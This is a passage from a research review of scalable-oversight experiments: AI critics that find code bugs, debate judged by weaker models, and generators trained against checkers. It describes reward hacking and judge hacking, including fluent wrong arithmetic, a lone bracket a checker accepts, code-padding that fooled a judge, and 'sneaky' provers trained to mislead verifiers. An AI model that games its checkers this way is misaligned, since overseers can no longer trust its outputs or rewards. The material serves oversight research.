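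These later studies address different questions, so it is uncertain whether the gain from 2023 holds for current models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (2026)*, a survey, still uses Cohen and colleagues' paper as its main example of one model examining another. The gain may well be smaller now, because reasoning models often check their answers before giving them, and the mistakes that remain are probably more consistent. A fair comparison would also give the simpler methods 14 calls per claim, for example to compare independent answers from several models.

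### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's written critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found about 50% more of the flaws that human writers had deliberately planted to make summaries misleading.

But a model may recognise a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. To measure this, the researchers compared three abilities on the same scale:

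- Producing: the average quality of a single answer.
- Recognising: the quality of the better-rated of two answers, when the model rates how likely each is to contain a flaw.
- Explaining: the quality of the better of two answers, when the choice depends on how serious a flaw the model's critique points out, as judged by a person.

If a model could explain flaws as well as it recognises them, its critiques would be as useful as its ratings for choosing between answers. For summaries, using either to choose gave better results than taking a single answer, but ratings worked better than critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Larger models did write better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

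Among the other tasks, recognising was also ahead on 3SAT puzzles, but explaining was ahead on addition and the RACE reading test. Explaining may have had the advantage there because, unlike in the recognising test, a person (or, on the synthetic tasks, a program) throws out invalid critiques, so the critic can point to a flaw it is unsure about.

Saunders and colleagues interpret the gap on summaries as a sign that models detect some problems that they fail to put into words. Another explanation they offer is that a model may have learned to recognise the writing style of people whose summaries tend to be poor, which would help it rate summaries without giving it any flaw to report.

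The critiques also helped large models revise their summaries, provided the system generated several critiques and chose the one the model rated most helpful. Small models barely improved theirs. Even for large models, generating several revisions without a critique and choosing the best one seemed to work at least as well with a similar amount of computation.

### Critics that find bugs and invent them

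*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested written critique on programs that ChatGPT had written for real users. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, so that there were known errors to look for. The contractors had to confirm that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on contractors' ratings of critiques.

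In one example, a program is supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path begins with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness and suggested a function that compares whole folder names.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and next because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. The researchers don't claim that the models would beat the best human reviewers.

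The models also reported trivial or non-existent problems far more often than people did. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but still often. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques frequently deleted its comments, so they reported fewer such problems than the model did. Compared with contractors working alone, they reported more of these problems but wrote more thorough reviews.

The two published accounts of this research differ on what the headline 63% figure measures. The paper's abstract reports that, for naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

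In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these weren't code. When it reported a problem, contractors reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave flawless-rated answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. So CriticGPT was probably finding real problems, but the comparison is imperfect because a critique may persuade a reader to mark down a good answer. OpenAI acknowledges that invented problems sometimes led people to make mistakes.

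One cause of invented flaws is that developers often ask for a critique whether or not the answer has flaws. Saunders and colleagues had their model critique even perfect answers, and used a separate score to decide whether each critique was worth using. Training can also fail to discourage invented flaws, as it did with the proof checker in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

### How many flaws to report

Suppose a critic has four possible bugs to report, and the chances that they are real are 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%. Reporting only the first gives 0.9 real bugs and 0.1 false ones on average. Reporting all four gives 1.9 real bugs and 2.1 false ones. The critic finds more than twice as many real bugs, but slightly more than half of its comments are wrong on average.

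McAleese and colleagues could adjust the trade-off between finding bugs and making false claims without retraining the critic. Their system produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus gave longer critiques that found more bugs and contained more false claims. They didn't know which setting would be best for producing training data.

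Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a rule for deciding which comments are worth making. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, its expected value is

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose missing a real bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Then a comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right, so the critic should report the first three bugs. If catching a bug saves only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%, and the critic should report only the first. Even a correct comment about a typo may save less time than it takes to check.

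### Finding the error that experts found

To tell a real flaw from an invented one, researchers need to know where the errors are. FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues' collection, contains long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. For most of the flawed solutions, experts marked the faulty step or sentence, described the error, or both.

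The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows the best model score on each task, so the two model columns may come from different models. F1 measures the verdicts, with 1 as a perfect score. The last two columns give the share of errors whose descriptions matched the experts'.

| Material | Best verdicts (F1) | Errors named, best model | Errors named, human baseline |
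|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA science questions | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| TheoremQA problems | 0.87 | 87% | – |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Wrong arguments with a right verdict | – | 40% | 26% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The 0.80 for GPQA is less impressive than it looks, because a checker that called every solution correct would score 0.67. GPT-4o's verdicts on these questions were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4's, but it was worse at identifying the error. When o3 received the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the experts' 79% of the time, ten percentage points more than the best model without the correct solution. So models miss some errors that they could find with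 a correct solution for comparison. GPT-5 also had trouble finding the first wrong step in olympiad proofs.

The lowest score is for arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but give a faulty reason. A second critic faces this kind of task when the first critic invents a flaw in an answer that really is wrong. However, the human baseline was only 26%, so experts may often disagree about what is wrong with such an argument. All the scores also depend on a Claude model that decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

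### Code review with more context

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested newer critics on recent changes to popular open-source software. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. It found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the code and run it. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. The researchers consider CriticGPT, which was given only short pieces of code, unsuitable for this kind of work.

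More context can therefore improve both sides of the trade-off. A reviewer that sees only one function may report that its input is unchecked when code in another file already checks it. Giving the reviewer that file removes the false alarm without making it less strict. This fits the experiments on reviewing planned actions, where checkers rejected correct work less often once they could see the missing results.

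In a separate test, the reviewer looked for bugs that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's own code. It found a large share of them using a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code. It found fewer bugs in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than in code written by people. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster as the budget shrank. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so shared blind spots could explain these results, but so could a difference in how hard the bugs are to find.

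An earlier review model first reported the bugs in this test, so the test probably underrepresents bugs that such models tend to miss. The reviewer could find a smaller share of all bugs than it found here.

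## Experiments on debate before a weaker judge

A developer can usually check a possible bug by running the code, but readers of critiques of harder material often have no such test. Debate is proposed for those cases. Its theorems assume a judge that makes no mistakes, so experiments are needed to find out how well a small language model or a layperson judges.

### Why the baseline matters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as the baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single model argues unopposed. In that paper's version, and in several later ones, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

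The rule for which answer the consultant defends has a large effect on the comparison. If a judge believes whatever the consultant argues, and the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead argues for its own answer, and is right 75% of the time, so is the judge. A debate after which the judge is right 65% of the time does better than the first kind of consultancy but worse than the second.

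Researchers call the second kind open consultancy. It resembles ordinary use, where someone asks a model a question and the model defends the answer it chose. The assigned version is closer to a model trying to mislead, which is the danger debate is supposed to guard against.

### Hidden texts and visible problems

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues had more success a year later, using human judges who couldn't see the passage in question and human debaters who could read and quote it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael recalls hiring half of New York University's debate team. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)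 attributes many of the errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues got a similar result with language models as debaters. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Part of the advantage therefore probably came from the debaters finding the right lines for the judge.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge was less capable than the debaters but could often see everything they saw. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and in some of these settings debate did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues call the interpretation "somewhat complicated". They found some evidence that judges become more accurate as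 debaters become more capable, as supporters of debate hope. But the preliminary results in *NYU Debate Training Update* show the same rise in baselines that lack debate's distinctive features. More capable debaters may give the judge better information whether or not they have an opponent.

The judges in the 2023 experiment also started with no strong opinion about the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tests people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and concludes that debate helps them too.

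### A critic that is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to the case where nothing is hidden. Their debate has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic, which is the same model in a different role, reads the solution, decides whether it is correct and gives its reasons.
3. Both write two rounds of speeches. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's current speech.
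4. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend a view it doesn't hold. The baseline is open consultancy, which is the same procedure without the critic. In two shorter versions, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's first response.

The researchers used 976 competitive-programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires working out the rule that turns some coloured grids into others and applying it to a new grid. The researchers tried three pairings of debater and judge on code and two on puzzles, and in each pairing the debater solved more problems than the judge. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%.

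They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting right answers and one for spotting wrong ones. The checker in the earlier table of 100 answers has an F1 of 89% for right answers and 72% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 81%. A checker that accepted all 100 answers would be 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 41%, because it would never spot a wrong answer.

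The table also includes a later test on olympiad mathematics, which the researchers added in June to their online account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* All figures are macro-F1 in percent.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
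| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the original five pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows and made no measurable difference in the next two. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points in those two, but not smaller ones. The paper gives the range of gains as 7 to 16 points because the Qwen gain on code fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge.

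In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first response reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so the speeches added almost nothing. The critique also helped judges in a way that a second defence of an answer did not. Adding a second consultant with its own solution made judges no more accurate in one pairing and significantly less accurate in another.

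On mathematics, comparing debate with consultancy overstates the benefit of adding a critic. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. Hearing the proposer defend its work had made the judge too willing to agree, and the critic only reversed that effect. Comparing debate with the solution alone is more useful for deciding whether to add a critic, and debate did better in four of the eight rows.

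### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Where debate helped in the original experiment, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The paper reports that these false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while rejections of right answers hardly changed. These figures appear to be shares of all answers, right and wrong. The accuracy gains the researchers published later are consistent only with a drop of about 23 to 28 points in the false acceptance rate, measured as a share of wrong answers.

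Those accuracy figures were published because Michael questioned the use of macro-F1 in a comment on the online account. Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random. A judge that accepts half the answers gets a macro-F1 of 50%, while one that accepts 90% gets about 40%. Since consultancy makes judges agree more often, some of debate's advantage could have come from this effect.

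The researchers accepted the point and checked. On code, the larger Qwen judge accepted 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges that accepted solutions at random at those rates would differ by about one point of macro-F1, while the difference in the experiment was 14 points. Across the three pairings, balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward an even split, rose by 13 to 14 points, and plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11.

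### Two conditions for debate to help

In all five original pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but debate helped in only three. This generation-verification gap therefore isn't enough to ensure that debate helps. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead.

The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as it was in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better, so its assessments could not help the judge.

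The judge must also test the critic's claims rather than trust them. Elasky and colleagues describe a case where this worked. The programming task was to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than n. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. In a tree with three points, the whole tree has size 3 and the other two subtrees each have size at least 1, so the total is at least 5. The judge worked through the suggested input and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic after trying the sample inputs.

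In another case, a program printed the wrong result for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which didn't exist in the code, and dismissed the objection. In the reviewed sample, this judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, the judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts.

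The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would matter alone. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings don't establish a law.

In the June account, they go further and suggest that judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because problems the critic gets wrong are usually hard for the judge too. But in the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's, as it would be if they simply copied the critic. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may also share blind spots.

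If the judge only copies the critic, a system could use the critic's verdict directly. Keeping a weaker judge makes sense if people trust it more than the critic, but it protects them only if it can reject the critic's verdict when the critic is wrong.

### A better judge or a better prompt

Elasky and colleagues also reran the judging on code with the debaters' model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of the 35B judge. Separately, they removed instructions that told the judge to distrust the proposer and work out its own test cases.

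| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The debate score stayed near 84 in every case, while the consultancy score rose. The last gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse when it had no critic. The sceptical instructions seem to have encouraged it to invent failing inputs, often with arithmetic mistakes, and reject working programs. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, so simpler prompts do not help every judge.

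For anyone who can afford the larger model and trusts it, using it as the judge gets most of the benefit without a debate.

### An earlier failure

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. Showing the judge only the solutions worked at least as well as both debate and consultancy in nearly every condition.

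The worst results came from debates in which two models each proposed a solution to a coding problem. With the GPT-5 models, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after reading speeches from two separate consultants and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts after a debate were right only 11% of the time. The judge could reject both, but the exchange between two confident models answering each other's objections seems to have led it to conclude that at least one must be right.

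The May paper blames faulty tests. In one task, the instructions ask for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the test counted that as a mistake. A review of all 1,140 tasks in the benchmark, BigCodeBench, found at least one flaw in 57% of them.

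Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation. The February experiments already used a partly repaired version of the benchmark. They also included ARC-AGI puzzles, whose answers are exact grids, and the GPT-5 judge was again right less often after a debate with one proposer (72.6%) than after consultancy (78.0%). The judges were small models, so the results are also consistent with the later finding that debate fails when the judge can't or doesn't check the arguments. When the researchers generated four versions of each speech and kept the best, accuracy on the ARC-AGI puzzles rose to 80.1% after debate and fell to 75.0% after consultancy. This suggests that the quality of the arguments matters, at least on hard problems.

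### When a little fact-checking hurts

In a small experiment, a judge did worse when it could look up some of the facts. The researcher wrote descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama-3.3-70B, which could read the descriptions, each argued for one of the answers. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could ask another model whether they supported a particular statement. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

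| Statements the judge could check | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B as judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B as judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

Sometimes the judge checked a statement that was essentially true and got "no" because of a detail, which made the honest debater look unreliable. For example, it asked whether one side had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the model that answered should have replied that the text didn't address this. At other times, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded that this debater was right. The first mistake was more common with the larger judge and the second with the smaller one.

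The increase is clear for the larger judge, although its last figure comes from only 39 debates. For the smaller judge, with 318 debates per figure, part of the increase could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a few fact-checks can make a judge worse, but it did not include consultancy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether debate is better than the alternatives. A more careful fact-checker might remove much of the problem.

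All these debates were in ordinary prose, without the strict rules that the theorems require. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this kind of debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Experts who can change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the contest with a search for agreement. Two expert models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

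The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, chosen because the experts disagreed on them and exactly one expert was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates used for comparison, each expert had to defend its first answer to the end.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
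| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The 62.1% is well above the 49.2% for debate, but tossing a coin between the two experts' answers would also have beaten debate, since it would have been right half of the time. On average, taking the better expert's first answer would have beaten every arrangement that used a judge. The discussion improved on the better expert only with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, by less than 3 points.

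The experts agreed on about 98% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often debate leads the two experts to agree on the right answer. This may still be useful, but when they agree on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepts it.

The experts' confidence ratings do little to show when they have agreed on a wrong answer. The experts rated their confidence as high, medium or low, which the researchers converted to 75%, 50% and 25%. The average squared error of these ratings was around 0.1 when a model settled on the right answer and around 0.5 when it settled on the wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would have errors of 0.06 and 0.56, so the experts were probably confident most of the time, whether right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues instead conclude that better-calibrated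 experts reach the truth more often.

Stronger judges gained less from disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed debate by about 3 points for stronger ones. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, where debate failed with some of the weakest judges and helped less once the judge was as capable as the critic. Debate may be most useful when the judge can follow an objection but wouldn't have thought of it.

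### Adversarial roles and fixed positions

Jiang and colleagues present their result as an argument for cooperation over adversarial debate, but their experiment changes several things at once. The cooperating experts had a different goal from the debaters, they could change their answers, and they usually left the judge with a single answer instead of a choice. Each debater had chosen its own answer, but exactly one was right, so the other had to keep defending a mistake even after reading a good refutation.

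To find out which change mattered, researchers could tell debaters to win but let them concede, or tell them to cooperate but not let them change their answers. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that experiments designed around debate don't carry over to other oversight methods, and propose a common benchmark for comparing the methods.

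The successful debates of May 2026 don't support adversarial roles either. Michael commented that a critic that is free to agree sounds more like part of an elaborate grading system than an opponent, and the researchers accepted that their version isn't adversarial. Letting debaters choose a side isn't enough to make debate work, since debaters in the February experiments could choose too and debate still failed. But forcing a model to keep defending an answer it would otherwise give up looks like a poor way to inform a weak judge.

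The case against adversarial incentives is much weaker. None of the 2026 experiments trained a debater to win, so they tested how models behave when prompted to argue. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honest, and say that both methods are vulnerable if they aren't. An opponent is most valuable when one model is trying to mislead the judge, and cooperation is most dangerous when both are. Even honest experts can start with the same wrong answer and so have no disagreement to resolve, but the experiment excluded such questions.

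## Experiments on training a generator against a checker

The experiments described so far did not train the generator on the checker's verdicts. Developers can use those verdicts as the training reward, which is appealing when a task has no answer key. Training then reinforces whatever the checker accepts, so a wrong answer that convinces the checker gets the same reward as a right one. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking when a model learns to get the reward without doing the task.

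In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how far this goes on the school arithmetic problems of Cobbe and colleagues. The generator wrote eight solutions to each problem, the checker scored them, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. The checker stayed fixed and saw no reference answer. Wang set each checker's passing mark so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. The table shows the results for a generator with half a billion parameters.

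| Checker | Wrong solutions accepted, before training | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy, before training | Generator's accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

This generator was still at 32% after 150 steps with true answers as the reward, so its lack of progress under the largest checker may have nothing to do with that checker. The two smaller checkers probably contributed to the drops seen under them. A generator three times as large gained about 5 points with true answers as the reward, but made no clear gain with any checker.

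Before training, approval by the 7B checker multiplied by 5 the odds that a solution was right. Late in training, approval multiplied the odds by at most about 2, even assuming the checker accepted every right solution. A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how often the checker will accept wrong answers from a generator trained against it.

The wrong solutions that the checker accepted were mostly fluent. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B checker accepted the solution.

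*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same effect outside mathematics, in generators rewarded for meeting lists of criteria on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the reward rose sharply, while the score from a stronger panel of judges improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger gpt-oss-120B as the checker, the generator was still improving at the end of training.

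### Which flaws a generator finds

A generator can exploit a flaw in the checker only if it sometimes produces an answer that triggers the flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use this to predict which flaws a generator will find. They multiply how often the generator produces a pattern by how often the checker wrongly accepts it, and call the result the pattern's exposure. For example, if a generator writes 256 answers per training step, 1% of them are a lone "{", and the checker accepts 80% of those, then about two of these answers earn a reward at each step.

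The researchers planted 14 such patterns at different rates in the generator's earlier training data. The generator learned to exploit the checker in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern it exploited first was always the one it had been exposed to most. The pattern that the checker accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs. The planting was necessary because the original generator had produced these patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers. Without it, the generator did not learn to exploit the checker within 300 steps, though much longer training might give a different result.

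The generator exploited the checker only on hard problems. The checker accepts most of the eight answers to an easy problem, so an accepted bracket scores only slightly above their average. When the problem is hard, the bracket may be the only answer that earns a reward, in which case training reinforces it strongly.

High accuracy on ordinary tests also doesn't guarantee that a checker is hard to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two related checkers with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate checker in all three runs and the other in only one of three. The more accurate checker accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, and the other accepted it on 13%. Wang, by contrast, found that checkers that were better at telling right from wrong accepted fewer wrong answers late in training. The results probably differ because Wang's generators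 learned to write fluent wrong solutions, which ordinary tests include, whereas few tests include a lone bracket.

Developers can close a loophole once they notice it. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for software agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge model to accept wrong work. Adding a check on the style of the outputs stopped this. A less visible problem, such as a wrong sum, would be harder to notice than strange code.

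### The prover-verifier game

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues had a model deliberately look for such loopholes so that the checker could learn from them. They call the generator a prover, the checker a verifier, and the setup a prover-verifier game. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the checker's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the generator's. The two models trained on separate halves of a set of school arithmetic problems with known answers.

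Each round has the same steps:

1. The checker learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its training data is half right and half wrong, and comes from the original generator and from all earlier rounds.
2. The generator learns to raise its score from this checker. A prompt assigns it the "helpful" or the "sneaky" role.
3. The new solutions join the checker's training data. Both models then return to their original weights, so that only the data carries over.

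The reward rule compares each solution's score from the checker with the scores of other solutions that the generator wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution with an average score or lower gets −1. One that scores 0.6 above average gets +0.6 if it fits the role and −0.6 if it doesn't. In the helpful role, a correct solution that the checker scores low can therefore get a lower reward than an incorrect one that it scores high.

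A more natural rule, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit its role, worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly drifted into different styles, so the checker could learn to recognise the style without learning about correctness. In support of this, a tiny model could easily tell the two roles apart throughout training under that rule. Under the first rule, it could do little better than guess by the last round.

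The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gave 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's, which made the father 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so a checker has to compare it with the question to find the mistake.

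To test the checkers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new generators solely to fool them. Checkers from later rounds took longer to fool. Some of these attacks still worked on the small checker until round 4. After the initial round, no attack fooled a checker ten times as large within 8,000 steps. This is good evidence that retraining helps against the kinds of attack the researchers tried, but a different attack might still work.

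The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which the generator's reward was the checker's score. In each round, the generator learned to fool the checker, and they then retrained the checker on the results. Fooling it generally took longer the next time. So retraining can slow exploitation even when the generator's reward ignores the true answers. But the checker still needed those answers for its training, and a developer who has them could use them to reward the generator directly.

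The size of the checker mattered too. When the checker had a ten-thousandth of the generator's computation, training became unstable, and the generator answered a question about somebody's age in dollars. A checker as large as the generator didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the generator could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

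### Can people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. For comparison, they trained another generator only to get the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily trained ones.

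People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly with each round of the game. By the end, the generator solved many more problems, and its helpful solutions were no easier or harder to check than those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker and comes from a pilot study with ten people. They became worse at spotting the errors in later rounds, which could mean that solutions that fool a small checker also tend to fool people. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may just have got tired, and Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed.

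### The legibility tax

The generator from the game solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the generator from the game and 80% for the other. OpenAI says the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone, which would mean the original model solved about 40%.

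Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the experiment's design. The generator had no private space to work in, so its reasoning had to be legible as well as correct. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared weights, which may be why the helpful role's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. The reward rule probably contributed too, because it can heavily penalize a correct but unconvincing solution.

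Kirchner and colleagues also did not compare the game with a simpler remedy, which is to stop training for correctness early. That training made solutions illegible only gradually, so stopping early might have given a similar compromise between correctness and legibility. They mention this option but say they know of no principled way to decide when to stop.

### Solving first and translating later

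Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that people can check. In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, only to get right answers, and then did not train it further. A second copy of Llama-2-7B, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution so that a checker, Qwen2-1.5B, would rate it as convincing. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

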